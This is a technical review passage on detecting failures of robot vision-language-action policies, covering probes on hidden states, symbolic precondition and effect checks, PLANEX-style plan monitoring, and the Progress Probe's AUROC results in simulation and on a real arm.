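max(0, *m*(*t*) + *φ*(*z*ₜ) − *φ*(*z*′ₜ))²

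*z*ₜ comes from the original prompt and *z*′ₜ from the swapped one. The penalty is zero only when *z*′ₜ exceeds *z*ₜ by at least the margin *m*(*t*), which grows from 0.5 at the start of the task to 2.5 at the end. Early in the task the arm's movements fit either instruction, so a small difference is enough. A second term in the loss keeps the readings close to actual progress.

The new probe's reading stayed near 1 under the swapped prompt and fell normally under the original one, but *R*² dropped from 0.95 to 0.33. Part of the drop comes from the labels, because the true progress on a swapped task is unknown and "no progress" is only a stand-in. Another part comes from the layer the probe reads. When the researchers trained the same kind of probe on every layer, the probes were insensitive to the noun in layers 0 to 4, and from the middle layers on their *R*² never rose much above 0.39.

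The result also falls short of strong decodability, which requires a probe to handle the change without retraining, because this probe had trained on noun swaps. The result does show that layer 10 contains information about whether the instruction matches the scene. It is still unknown whether the same probe would handle a different change, such as a plate in a new position.

### Information the policy doesn't act on

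When Bhardwaj and colleagues ran π0.5 on a fruit-picking task with the new noun in the prompt, it still reached for the original fruit in all 10 episodes. A probe at layer 10 can therefore detect a mismatch that has no visible effect on the robot's behavior.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, found the same gap on a larger scale. They kept each LIBERO scene fixed and changed the instruction to request another object that was visible and within reach. π0.5 went for the originally requested object in 86.5% of trials and for the newly requested one in 13.0%. For GR00T N1.7, a policy from Nvidia, the figures were 96.5% and 1.3%. Yet linear probes identified the newly requested object almost perfectly in both policies. The probes read the instruction's tokens, which include the object's name, so their accuracy is unsurprising. It shows that fine-tuning hadn't erased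 the name, but not that the policy had chosen that object.

Prompts are an extreme case, because the network receives the words directly. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, a probe on the late layers of each language-using policy identified the type of prompt with over 99% accuracy. Yet π0.5 completed its task in 29 of 30 attempts when the prompt told it not to.

Other information that probes can read does matter for behavior. In the same work, probes predicted the policy's movements with an *R*² of 0.97 to 0.98. When the researchers removed the probe directions from the hidden states while the policy was running, the rollouts failed. This is evidence that the policy relies on those directions, although the removal could also cause failures by producing states that the later layers have never received.

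### Injecting progress

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested whether progress is steerable by editing π0.5's hidden state at layer 0 so that the robot would appear to be 20% further along in the task. They had trained a separate progress probe for each of the 18 layers, and the probes beyond layer 0 gave the same readings as without the edit. The movements didn't change as intended either. Across five demonstrations with five edits each, they stayed far from the movements that the demonstration contained at the later point. The researchers conclude that progress is not steerable.

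They also point out that the test was narrow. It used one direction at one layer with a fixed strength, so a stronger edit or edits at several layers might have worked. All their experiments were in simulation with one family of policies.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA. Shifting the policy's hidden state along the bare probe direction had at most three quarters of the effect achieved when the shift also accounted for how the final layers convert the hidden state into movements. A failed injection along a bare probe direction may therefore mean that the direction was poorly chosen.

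*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* changed what π0.5 did by editing its hidden states along probe directions, both in simulation and on a real robot. It recalculated the size of each edit from the current hidden state so that the probe's reading always fell in the target range. The share of rollouts in which the robot picked up a full coffee mug by its handle instead of its rim rose from 14% to 74%. The robot also chose a banana over a metal fork to put in a blender in all 50 rollouts, up from 52%. The negative result for progress therefore can't be extended to grasps or choices of object.

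### What a monitor needs

A monitor never edits the hidden state, so steerability arguably doesn't matter to it. A barometer helps to forecast rain even though moving its needle doesn't change the weather. Progress readings have been useful in the same way. Bhardwaj and colleagues built a monitor on a probe that reads progress, and it separated failed from successful simulated rollouts with an AUROC of 0.909.

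A correlation learned in familiar scenes may not hold in unfamiliar ones, where failures are more likely. When Mahato and Ren applied a probe they had trained on partly hidden images to images from a jittering camera, its AUROC fell from 0.972 to 0.689. Even the 0.972 may be inflated, because the training and test rollouts had the same tasks, starting positions and random seed.

Changing the task can have a similar effect. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained progress probes on some of the ten VLABench tasks and tested them on the rest. Averaged over the possible choices of training tasks, *R*² on the unseen tasks rose from about 0.05 with one training task to 0.37 with three, then leveled off. The best choices reached about 0.85 with eight training tasks, and some choices gave values below zero.

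A correlation can also fail on a familiar task if the mistake barely affects the hidden state. On a real robot pouring coffee beans into a bowl, the progress monitor's AUROC over single steps was 0.26, so it tended to give higher scores to steps where nothing had gone wrong. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a few spilled beans take up too little of the image to change the hidden state much.

A monitor therefore does not need steerability, but it does need strong decodability for the facts it checks. Suppose the instruction asks for the apple and the robot carries the pear to the plate. The layer-0 probe, with its *R*² of 0.95, would show normal progress, so a monitor built on it would raise no alarm. The layer-10 probe would show no progress, so its monitor would correctly raise one. But the layer-10 probe's readings of ordinary progress are much noisier, which would make false alarms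 harder to avoid.

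## Checking predicates against the expected course of a task

Whether a false reading of grasped(bowl_1) indicates a failure depends on the stage of the task, even when the probe is correct. The atom should be false at the start of the bowl task and true when the bowl is halfway to the plate. A monitor therefore also needs a description of the task that lists the atoms that should hold at each stage, and rules for when a mismatch counts as a failure. Lu and colleagues connected their probes to a program that can apply such rules, but they did not measure how many failures it would catch.

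### From OpenVLA to a belief store

The program is DIARC, a cognitive architecture, meaning software that stores a robot's knowledge and goals as symbols and reasons about them with explicit rules. Scheutz, Williams and colleagues' *An Overview of the Distributed Integrated Cognition Affect and Reflection DIARC Architecture* describes it as a set of separate components that developers can combine in many ways. Lu and colleagues added a component that exchanges data with OpenVLA and left the policy almost unchanged.

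A rollout starts when a user picks a command in DIARC's interface, such as picking up the bowl between the plate and the ramekin. DIARC sends the command to a server that runs both OpenVLA and the LIBERO simulator. While OpenVLA moves the simulated arm, the server copies the hidden states of two layers at each step, the most accurate layer for object atoms and the most accurate for robot atoms. Two probes turn these vectors into 0s and 1s. When the output for grasped(bowl_1) is 1, the new component adds the statement grasped(bowl_1) to DIARC's belief store, the list of statements that DIARC currently treats as true.

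The interface shows the camera image next to the list of atoms and updates about 5 to 10 times a second. An atom turns green when it becomes true and red when it becomes false. After the task, the user can drag a slider back through the steps and compare each image with its atoms. One example for this display is on-table(bowl_1) turning green, although Lu and colleagues had dropped that predicate before training the probes.

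Lu and colleagues demonstrate only display and tracking, and report no failure-detection or false-positive rates. They suggest that DIARC might one day intervene when the atoms contradict each other, but the current system does not stop or correct the arm.

### Four checks

With the atoms stored, a program can run four checks at every step. Lu and colleagues mention two, which check for contradictions and for subgoals. The other two come from robot planning, where engineers describe an action by what must be true before it and what it changes.

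A contradiction is a pair of atoms that cannot both be true. In Lu and colleagues' example, a bowl is on the plate and inside the drawer at the same time.

A precondition must be true before an action makes sense. Opening the gripper above the plate makes sense only if grasped(bowl_1) is true.

An effect is what the action should bring about. Shortly after the gripper closes on the bowl, grasped(bowl_1) should be true.

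A deadline is the latest time a rollout should reach a subgoal. If successful rollouts usually have the bowl in the gripper by step 60, a rollout without it at step 90 is probably failing. Bhardwaj and colleagues also take their expected schedule from successful demonstrations, but compare it with a single progress number instead of atoms.

For the bowl task, the four checks might look like this, with invented numbers:

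```
at every control step t:
    read the atoms from the probes

    if on(bowl_1, plate_1) and inside(bowl_1, drawer_1):
        alarm: contradiction

    if the gripper opens above the plate and not grasped(bowl_1):
        alarm: false precondition

    if the gripper closed 10 steps ago and not grasped(bowl_1):
        alarm: missing effect

    if t > 90 and grasped(bowl_1) has never been true:
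        alarm: missed deadline
```

Different failures trigger different checks. If the gripper closes on empty air and the arm moves toward the plate anyway, the effect check raises an alarm ten steps after the gripper closes. The same check catches a robot that picks up the wrong bowl, because grasped(bowl_1) stays false. If the bowl slips out on the way to the plate, the effect check has already passed, and the precondition check doesn't raise an alarm until the gripper opens above the plate. An arm that hovers above the bowl without closing the gripper violates only the deadline. A bowl that lands upside down on the plate breaks none of the rules, because no atom describes the bowl's orientation.

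The effect check can also raise false alarms, because some policies retry after a failed grasp and succeed on the second attempt. A monitor could ignore the first miss and rely on the deadline, but it would then take longer to stop a robot that is carrying nothing.

These checks assume that the atoms are right. If a probe meant to detect a held object had instead learned to detect a closed gripper, a robot that closed its gripper on air would pass every check until it reached the plate.

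### Atoms that overlap

Contradiction rules are easy to get wrong. The rule that a bowl cannot be both in the gripper and on the plate fails in Lu and colleagues' example, where both atoms are true just before the gripper opens. A rule that a grasped bowl cannot be on the table would also fail, after the gripper closes but before the arm lifts.

Both rules hold in the task's resting states but fail during transitions. An engineer can find such mistakes by checking each rule against the simulator's labels for successful rollouts and deleting any rule that a successful rollout violates. The rule about the plate and the drawer should pass this test, because the arm needs many steps to get from one to the other.

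Even with a correct rule, the contradiction check tests the probes, whereas the other three checks test the task. A real bowl is never on the plate and in the drawer at once, so if both atoms are read as true, at least one probe is wrong, though the robot may be doing fine. Conversely, a bowl that has rolled onto the floor can disrupt the task without producing a contradiction. The check could still be useful, for example if unfamiliar scenes cause errors in the probes before they cause errors in the policy, but Lu and colleagues did not test this.

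### Wrong readings

Lu and colleagues' averages over whole predicates don't show how often the reading of a single atom is wrong or whether its errors come in clusters, and both strongly affect false alarms.

Suppose that the probe for one atom is wrong in 2% of frames, independently from frame to frame. A stretch of 100 frames lasts about 17 seconds at OpenVLA's speed. The chance of at least one wrong reading in it is

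1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

If a rule depended on this atom throughout, it would raise a false alarm in most successful rollouts, although the probe is 98% accurate.

A common remedy is to change the stored value only after three readings in a row agree on the new one. The chance that three given frames are all wrong is 0.02³, or 0.000008. A run of three can start at 98 places in 100 frames, so the chance of a wrong change falls to about 0.08%. With ten atoms it would be about 0.8%, and with all 236 of Lu and colleagues' atoms about 17%. Tracking only the few atoms that the task depends on therefore helps.

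Errors in neighboring frames are not independent, because neighboring images are almost the same. If a wrong reading is followed by another nine times out of ten, and the overall error rate is still 2%, errors come in bursts of about ten frames. The chance of at least one wrong reading in 100 frames then falls to about 20%, but requiring three in a row only lowers the chance of a wrong change to about 16%, because most bursts are longer than that. A probe that confuses a closed gripper with a held bowl is wrong for the whole journey to the plate, so requiring more readings in a row does not correct the error.

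Waiting for repeated readings also delays detection. Two extra readings take a third of a second for OpenVLA, and two seconds for π0.5 if the robot executes each one-second action chunk in full. Some true changes are also too short to register. The goal atom on(bowl_1, plate_1) may be true only in the last frame, and a monitor that requires three readings would never record the success.

### The probe's own confidence

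DIARC receives a 1 whether the probe's output was 0.51 or 0.99, so the store doesn't record how uncertain the reading was.

That difference may itself be a sign of trouble. Yang and Mokalla summarized the confidence of their probes on π0.5's action expert over each LIBERO rollout and tested which summaries predicted failure. The confidence of the probe for movement direction was the strongest predictor. Summaries of the network's attention to the image also predicted failure, and the confidence of the probe for the gripper's state did so less well.

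Failed rollouts tend to run to the time limit, so almost any summary of a rollout might separate them from successes. Yang and Mokalla guarded against such artifacts by also training probes on random labels, and found that meaningful labels for the direction of movement were important to the signal. However, each summary covers a whole rollout, so the result shows that the information is present but not that a monitor could raise an alarm early enough to be useful. The result also fits a store of atoms somewhat awkwardly, because direction of movement isn't among Lu and colleagues' predicates, and the gripper's state, which is closest to *grasped*, gave the weaker signal.

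### Plan execution monitoring since 1971

Engineers were checking preconditions and effects more than fifty years ago. The Stanford Research Institute's robot Shakey had a television camera and a bar for pushing boxes from room to room. One program, STRIPS, planned its actions, and another, PLANEX, supervised them. Fikes designed PLANEX on the assumption that actions would sometimes fail and sensor data would sometimes be wrong (*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, 1971).

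For a plan of *n* actions, PLANEX computes *n* + 1 lists of facts, called kernels. It starts from the goal and works backward:

*K*ₙ₊₁ = the facts that make the goal true

*K*ᵢ = the preconditions of action *i*, plus every fact in *K*ᵢ₊₁ that action *i* does not itself add

If every fact in *K*ᵢ is true, the robot can carry out the plan from action *i* onward and reach the goal, provided that the actions work as described. Before each action, PLANEX looks for the highest-numbered kernel that is true, beginning with the goal. For a bowl task with the two actions "pick up the bowl" and "place it on the plate", the result would be:

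| Highest true kernel | Facts in it | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| *K*₃ | on(bowl_1, plate_1) | Stops, because the task is done |
| *K*₂ | grasped(bowl_1) | Places the bowl |
| *K*₁ | on-table(bowl_1) | Picks up the bowl |
| None | | Makes a new plan |

If the bowl slips back onto the table halfway, *K*₂ becomes false and *K*₁ true, and the robot picks the bowl up again. A monitor that tracked kernels could raise an alarm then, whereas the pseudocode above would wait for the gripper to open. The overlap between grasped and on(bowl_1, plate_1) causes no problem here either, because PLANEX takes the higher kernel when *K*₂ and *K*₃ are both true. But Lu and colleagues had dropped on-table, so their probes could not supply *K*₁. A monitor using those probes could detect that the bowl had left the gripper, but not whether it was back on the table or on the floor.

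Fikes works through an imagined run in which Shakey has to push three boxes together with a map that has several errors. Shakey bumps into a box that isn't on the map, takes a picture, corrects the map and tries the action again. It then finds two of the boxes already side by side, so it skips the step that would have pushed them together. When a door turns out to be closed, no kernel is true, and STRIPS plans a detour through two other doors that leads back to the last step of the original plan.

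Many facts appear in several kernels, and proving each one took a lot of computation for the computers of the time. PLANEX therefore arranged the kernels in a triangular table so that it tested each fact only once per search. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, called this a triangle table and also used it to store plans with variables in place of particular objects. A robot told to push a box under a window could then use a different box that was already there. Nilsson (1985), in *Triangle Tables*, later proposed the format as a general programming language for robots.

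PLANEX had two advantages that a monitor for OpenVLA lacks. First, it started every action itself, so it always had a record of the current action and its expected effects. OpenVLA outputs only movements, so the monitor has to infer the current action from the gripper, the arm and the atoms. Second, Shakey's facts came from its map, camera and collisions, while the facts in the DIARC-OpenVLA store come from the same network whose mistakes they are supposed to reveal.

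### A rule on the gripper

*NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu et al., 2026) gives a learned policy a plan of this kind. Before the robot moves, a fixed grammar splits the instruction into steps. For example, it splits "Put the black bowl in the bottom drawer of the cabinet and close it" into picking up the bowl, placing it in the drawer, and closing the drawer. A pointer marks the current step, and the policy receives that step's description along with the original instruction.

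The pointer moves to the next step only if a small classifier and a symbolic rule agree that the current one is finished. The classifier uses an average of the network's hidden states, together with the robot's joint and gripper readings, the descriptions of the current and next steps, and the time since the pointer last moved. The rule uses only the gripper. With *κ* as the last gripper command (1 for closed) and *w* as the distance between the fingers, it defines

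*h* = 1 if *κ* = 1 and *w* > *w*ₘᵢₙ, otherwise 0

When *h* is 1, the gripper has tried to close and something is keeping the fingers apart. A "pick" step can end only while *h* is 1. A "place" step can end only if *h* was 1 at some time during the step and the gripper has since received the command to open. For steps that need no grasp, the classifier's output alone determines when the step ends.

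Zhu and colleagues tested the rule on LIBERO-Long, a suite of ten tasks that mostly chain several steps, after training on only five demonstrations per task. They compared each move of the pointer with the simulator's record of when the robot finished the step. With the rule, the robot reached the milestone no more than three action chunks after 68.2% of the moves. Without it, the figure was 23.2%, so the classifier alone usually moved the pointer far too early. Monitors that rely only on learned readings of hidden states may make the same mistake, although this classifier had few demonstrations to learn from and a larger network might have given it better inputs.

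The rule made much less difference to the robot's success. The policy completed 40.6% of 500 test episodes with the rule and 39.0% without it, a difference of eight episodes. Identifying the current step correctly does not ensure that the policy can carry it out.

The rule can also miss errors. It would accept the wrong bowl, since any object keeps the fingers apart. If the bowl slips out on the way to the drawer, the rule for "place" still holds once the gripper opens, because the gripper held something earlier in the step. PLANEX would go back and pick up the bowl, but the pointer in *NS-VLA* never moves backward, so the policy would keep receiving the instruction to place the dropped bowl.

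### Mistakes that break no precondition

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *HelpMeOut* that a precondition check can miss almost all errors even with perfect information. They generated 20,000 episodes of household tasks, such as making toast and coffee, and put errors into 12,000 of them. The errors are based on clinical studies of people with brain injuries or dementia. Each episode is a list of symbolic actions by a person, not a recording or a robot rollout, so the monitor has an accurate record of what happened.

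One monitor replays the actions and raises an alarm whenever an action's precondition is false. On 500 test episodes, 312 of them faulty, it raised an alarm in fewer than 5% of the faulty ones. Its AUROC was 0.513, barely better than guessing.

This is mostly because Wang and colleagues kept only errors that a person could physically carry out, and in seven of the nine categories every action satisfies all of its formal preconditions. For example, someone can pour water onto instant coffee and never stir it, butter bread before toasting it, or put an unrelated object on the tray without violating any precondition. The checker can catch only some substitutions, such as stirring with a fork when the formal description of stirring requires a spoon.

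Another monitor receives the goal of the task and plans its own way there. When the person deviates, it plans again, and it raises an alarm if the new plan is longer. It also checks at the end whether the person has reached the goal. Wang and colleagues compared both with a trained neural network that reads each action together with a graph of the scene:

| Monitor | AUROC | Errors missed | Correct episodes with an alarm |
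|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition check | 0.513 | 95% | 0% |
| Planner | 0.887 | 10% | 62% |
| Trained network | 0.778 | 52% | 12% |

The "errors missed" column covers only errors that appear before the end of the episode. The planner has the best AUROC, but nearly all of its advantage comes from the check at the end, without which its AUROC is 0.669. In 75% of the episodes with an error before the end, its first alarm came before the error. People do things in a different order or walk back for something they forgot, and the planner flags these detours as errors. On a smaller set of 60 episodes, human judges reached an AUROC of 0.967 and raised false alarms in 17% of the correct episodes.

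The planner's false alarms are a reason to check the state of the task instead of comparing the robot's actions with one ideal plan. PLANEX checks the state with its kernels, so a detour passes the check as long as the required facts remain true.

The precondition result applies only partly to robots, because Wang and colleagues left out physically impossible actions, such as pouring from a kettle that nobody filled. A robot that closes its gripper on air and then tries to place the bowl makes this kind of mistake, so a precondition check with accurate atoms should catch it. A robot that delivers the wrong bowl is more like the person who takes jam instead of butter. It picked up an available bowl and put it on a free plate, so the preconditions held, and only a check on the intended effect, grasped(bowl_1) or on(bowl_1, plate_1), can detect the error.

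*HELM* (2026) replaces the rules with a trained network, arguing that feasibility rules miss errors of meaning and that engineers have to rewrite them for every environment. The small network takes in the scene, the proposed movement, the current subgoal and a memory of what the robot has already done, and estimates the probability that the movement will fail in 12 milliseconds per step. It can catch, for example, an attempt to place an object that the robot has already placed, which may look feasible in the camera image. A kernel check would also catch this, because the goal is already true. The network can also learn cases for which nobody has written a rule, but it needs examples of failure. It outputs only a probability, so an operator would get a warning about the next movement without learning which atom was wrong.

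## Comparing one progress number with the expected schedule

A monitor can also do without atoms and rules and estimate only how much of the task remains. In October 2026, Bhardwaj and colleagues published the Progress Probe, a monitor of this kind for π0.5. Its linear probe outputs a single number, about 1 when the robot has done nothing and about 0 when it has finished. The monitor subtracts the value expected at that moment in a successful rollout and raises an alarm when the difference gets too large.

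### The score

A linear regression predicts progress from π0.5's hidden states, averaged over the tokens in one layer. Its training labels are the progress values 1 − *t*/*T* from successful demonstrations.

The monitor also needs a schedule. With *μ* as the mean length of successful rollouts, a typical rollout at step *t* should have 1 − *t*/*μ* of the task left. The score is the probe's reading *τ̂* minus that value:

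*s*(*t*) = *τ̂*(*t*) − (1 − *t*/*μ*)

Suppose successful rollouts of the bowl task take 200 steps on average and the threshold is 0.25. At step 120, the expected fraction of the task remaining is 1 − 120/200 = 0.40. But the gripper has closed beside the bowl and the arm is still hovering over the table, so the probe estimates that 0.75 of the task remains, as it would at step 50 of a normal rollout. The score is 0.75 − 0.40 = 0.35, which is above the threshold, so the monitor raises an alarm. A robot ahead of schedule gets a negative score, which never raises an alarm.

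This works because π0.5 receives only the current images, joint readings and instruction, with no step counter, so the probe has to estimate the time from how the scene and the arm look. In a stalled rollout, they look as they would earlier in a demonstration.

### One number instead of a list

A frame's progress label depends only on its place in the recording, whereas Lu and colleagues needed the simulator to label 236 atoms in every frame. The method therefore also works on recordings from real robots, where no simulator tracks whether the bowl is in the gripper. Nobody has to write preconditions or contradiction rules for each task, and the probe has only about 2,000 weights.

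However, an alarm doesn't identify what went wrong. A reading of 0.75 at step 120 doesn't show whether the gripper missed the bowl, the bowl slipped out or the arm got stuck. PLANEX could choose Shakey's next action from the highest kernel that was true. With only a progress score, a robot can stop or call a person, but it has no basis for choosing between grasping again and continuing to the plate.

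Using a single number also assumes that the task always advances in the same order. If the demonstrations put a pot on the stove before the lid goes on the pot, a robot that first moves the lid out of the way may look confused from the probe's reading, while a list of atoms would still show what it had achieved. Some mistakes also don't slow the robot down. It can deliver the wrong bowl on schedule, and π0.5's early-layer progress reading barely changed when the instruction named a different fruit.

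### When an alarm is possible

The formula limits how early the monitor can react. If the probe's readings never exceed 1, then

*s*(*t*) ≤ 1 − (1 − *t*/*μ*) = *t*/*μ*

An alarm requires *s*(*t*) > *δ*, so it can only come after step *δμ*, which is 0.25 × 200 = 50 in the example. If the robot knocks the bowl off the table at step 10, it can't set off the alarm for another 40 steps, however clearly the hidden states reflect the accident.

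In the simulated tests, the Progress Probe caught none of the failures in the first quarter of the episode. The bound would explain this completely if the threshold were at least 0.25 and failed rollouts lasted about *μ* steps, but Bhardwaj and colleagues give neither figure. Many of the failures may also have begun after the first quarter. The bound is not strict, because a linear probe can in principle output more than 1, but it holds roughly if the readings are good. In an August 2026 test on one task, Bhardwaj and colleagues found an average error of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

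Lowering the threshold would shorten the wait, but with an error of 0.10 it can't go much lower. At 0.05, ordinary noise in the readings would stop many healthy rollouts.

The delay also applies later in the task. If a robot gets stuck at step 80, a perfect probe's reading stays at 0.60 while the schedule keeps falling, so the score grows by 1/200 per step and passes 0.25 only after step 130. A sudden setback can trigger the alarm sooner. For example, if the bowl falls back to the table and the reading jumps from 0.40 to 0.75, the score rises at once.

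Late in a rollout, the monitor acts as a timer. If readings stay at or above 0, then *s*(*t*) ≥ *t*/*μ* − 1, which exceeds the 0.25 threshold at every step after 250, so the alarm goes off whatever the robot is doing. A successful rollout that takes 260 steps would trigger it even with perfect readings, because its final score is 260/200 − 1 = 0.30. Tasks whose successful rollouts vary a lot in length therefore need a higher threshold, which delays every alarm.

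### 600 simulated rollouts

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the monitor in VLABench on six tasks that π0.5 completed reasonably often. They trained the probe on 300 successful demonstrations, 50 per task, with a fifth set aside for choosing the threshold. The test set had 600 rollouts, half of them failures.

They compared it with both versions of the detector in *SAFE*, which learns from rollouts labeled as successes and failures. For this comparison, SAFE received 300 failed rollouts in addition to the demonstrations. SAFE-MLP scores each hidden state separately and adds up the scores, while SAFE-LSTM has a memory of earlier states.

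The main external baseline was *Robometer*, a vision-language model with four billion parameters that Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) adapted to estimate progress from video and an instruction. They trained it on more than a million recordings, which cover 21 kinds of robot and include many failures. Bhardwaj and colleagues used it both as released and after fine-tuning on the data that SAFE received. For its expected schedule, they used Robometer's average progress curve on the 300 demonstrations instead of a straight line.

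| Monitor | AUROC per rollout | AUROC per step | Failures caught at 5% false positives | Mean time of alarm (share of rollout) | Milliseconds per reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Probe | 0.909 | 0.788 | 64% | 0.60 | 0.026 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.930 | 0.894 | 77% | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.923 | 0.851 | 72% | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Robometer, as released | 0.779 | 0.666 | 33% | 0.67 | 550 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0.922 | 0.830 | 72% | 0.56 | 550 |

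Over whole rollouts, the Progress Probe comes within about 0.02 of SAFE-MLP's score without having trained on any failures. It is much weaker at identifying the individual steps where something is wrong. Seven of the eleven other monitors in the comparison did better at this, including two that only check whether the camera images look unfamiliar.

The formula suggests why. After a robot gets stuck, the score climbs slowly, so the steps just after the failure still have low scores. The AUROC per rollout depends only on each rollout's highest score, so a late rise still counts. On average, the alarm came 60% of the way through the rollout, which may be too late to save a bowl but early enough to stop the robot from continuing for the remaining 40%.

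The Progress Probe's best result came on tasks the monitors hadn't trained on. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained each monitor on three of the six tasks and tested it on the other three, for all 20 possible splits. The Progress Probe scored 0.900 per rollout and 0.794 per step, almost the same as before, and SAFE-MLP scored 0.896 and 0.866. A version of FAIL-Detect, a monitor that learns what hidden states look like in successful rollouts and flags unfamiliar ones, fell from 0.904 to 0.634 per rollout. Progress seems to carry over to new tasks better than familiarity does, but someone still has to estimate the new task's expected length for the Progress Probe.

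### Is it only a timer?

Failed LIBERO rollouts always run to the time limit, so a program that only counts steps would separate them perfectly from successes, as the appendix of *SAFE* points out. *SAFE* therefore compares all rollouts of a LIBERO task at the length of the shortest one.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, measured how large this effect can be. They ran OpenVLA-OFT, which produces eight movements per computation, on LIBERO-Spatial. Successful rollouts took a median of 13 computations and failed ones 28, and the count alone had an AUROC of 1.000. Four real detectors scored between 0.836 and 1.000 over whole rollouts. Over only the first five computations of each rollout, they scored between 0.444 and 0.629, none clearly different from guessing.

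That cut may be too harsh, since a detector can't find a failure that hasn't happened yet. The test also had only 14 failures in 500 rollouts. Li and colleagues therefore ran another test with an extra mug on the table, which produced 51 failures, and compared only rollouts that were still running at a given moment. Three of the four detectors were no better than guessing at first, but two of them reached 0.70 to 0.79 by about the twelfth computation. All the rollouts in each comparison had run equally long, so a length advantage can't explain those figures.

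Bhardwaj and colleagues do not report cutting rollouts to equal length or making a comparison of this kind. Their score contains the term *t*/*μ*, so it rises with time unless the reading falls. This could also inflate the per-step AUROC, because they count every step after the failure onset as a failure, and those steps come at the end of a rollout.

Still, the results don't look like those of a pure timer. If all failures had run far past the usual length, the timer implicit in the formula would have caught nearly all of them, but the monitor caught only 64%. The same formula also had an AUROC of only 0.61 when Bhardwaj and colleagues used a worse probe, a linear one fitted to the hidden states of Robometer as released. It is unknown how much of the Progress Probe's 0.909 comes from elapsed time. Scoring the step count alone on the same rollouts would show this.

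A timer is slow to detect failures even when it separates them perfectly from successes. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that raises an alarm when a rollout has outlasted 95% of the successful ones. The alarm came 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, compared with 10 to 28 for their detector based on hidden states. A progress monitor is useful only if it raises the alarm earlier than this kind of rule.

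### Robometer and networks without robot training

As released, Robometer did clearly worse than the Progress Probe in simulation, and after fine-tuning it did slightly better. However, the fine-tuning needed 300 failed rollouts, while the probe needed none. Robometer also outputs the probability that the task has succeeded, but this was useless for monitoring, with an AUROC of about 0.51 before and after fine-tuning. This probability serves mainly to recognize a finished task, so a low value halfway through is normal.

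The Progress Probe's large speed advantage matters less if the robot carries out a full one-second chunk before π0.5 computes the next, because even Robometer then has time for one reading per chunk. The probe's more practical advantage is that it does not need a second large model running alongside the policy.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also asked whether the probe benefits from π0.5's training on robot movements. They fitted the same kind of probe to π0.5, to Robometer and to PaliGemma, π0.5's starting point before any robot training. The *R*² values are for progress in successful rollouts.

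| Network under the probe | *R*² for progress | AUROC for failures |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| PaliGemma | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Robometer, as released | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0.76 | 0.81 |

π0.5 comes out ahead on both measures. (Its AUROC is 0.93 here and 0.909 in the main comparison, a difference that Bhardwaj and colleagues don't explain.) They conclude that learning to predict actions gave π0.5 internal states that better reflect when it is about to fail.

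Alternatively, most of the signal may not depend on action training, since PaliGemma reaches 0.88 without any. A probe on PaliGemma has to rely on general visual features, such as where the arm and the fruit are in the image, and these are apparently enough to detect most stalled rollouts. Robometer was trained on far more robot video than PaliGemma, yet probes on its hidden states detected failures less well, which suggests that more robot video isn't what helps.

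### Six tasks on a real arm

For the hardware test, Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 60 demonstrations of each of six tasks and ran it on a Franka arm. They recorded 20 rollouts per task, half successes and half failures. Some of the tasks can go wrong without stopping the robot, such as moving an open bag of coffee without spilling any. These are the Progress Probe's AUROCs over single steps:

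| Task | Probe trained on all six tasks | Probe trained on three other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Stack one block on another | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Put a knife in a bowl | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Pick up one of two stacked spoons | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Move an open bag of candy | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Move an open bag of coffee | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Pour coffee beans into a bowl | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| Average as reported | 0.78 | 0.81 |

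The six figures in the first column average 0.72, not the reported 0.78. Using plain averages changes the ranking, putting the FAIL-Detect version that reads hidden states first with 0.76, although its reported average is 0.69. None of the reported averages for the monitors trained on all six tasks matches the plain average of the per-task figures. The reported averages may come from pooling the steps of all tasks before calculating a single AUROC, but the paper describes them as averages across tasks. The reported 0.81 for held-out tasks does match the average of its column.

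The coffee-pouring result is stranger. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that the spilled beans are small in the image, and that a spill can happen by chance even when the robot moves as it should.

These reasons would explain a score near 0.5, where the monitor can't tell the steps apart. They don't explain 0.26, which is worse than guessing, or why the score rises to 0.84 when the probe has never trained on pouring, with the same rollouts and the same hidden states. Perhaps hasty pours spill more often. A probe that knows the task would then see a robot ahead of schedule and give it a low score. A probe that doesn't know the task may give roughly the same reading throughout, and in that case the score is just a clock:

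*s*(*t*) = constant + *t*/*μ*

Steps after a spill always come late in a rollout, so a clock would rank them above most other steps. If the probe also ranked steps by elapsed time, the 0.84 is not evidence that it recognizes spills in unfamiliar tasks. With only ten failures per task, chance could also explain part of the gap.

### Blurred, noisy and partly hidden images

In their August 2026 paper, Bhardwaj and colleagues had used the same score for a different purpose, to detect that π0.5 had left the conditions it was trained for. They let π0.5 start a simulated task normally, then corrupted its camera images from 25%, 50% or 75% of the usual rollout length until the rollout ended. There were four kinds of corruption: blur, random noise, a color shift, and three black squares that together hid up to an eighth of the image.

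The probe was trained only on normal rollouts. SAFE was trained on two of the four corruptions, and the SAFE figures here come from the other two.

| Corruption | Progress score, per rollout | SAFE-MLP, per rollout | Progress score, per reading | SAFE-MLP, per reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.977 | 0.908 | 0.994 | 0.846 |
| Noise | 0.963 | 0.879 | 0.938 | 0.862 |
| Color shift | 0.950 | 0.854 | 0.750 | 0.811 |
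| Black squares | 0.948 | 0.934 | 0.802 | 0.858 |

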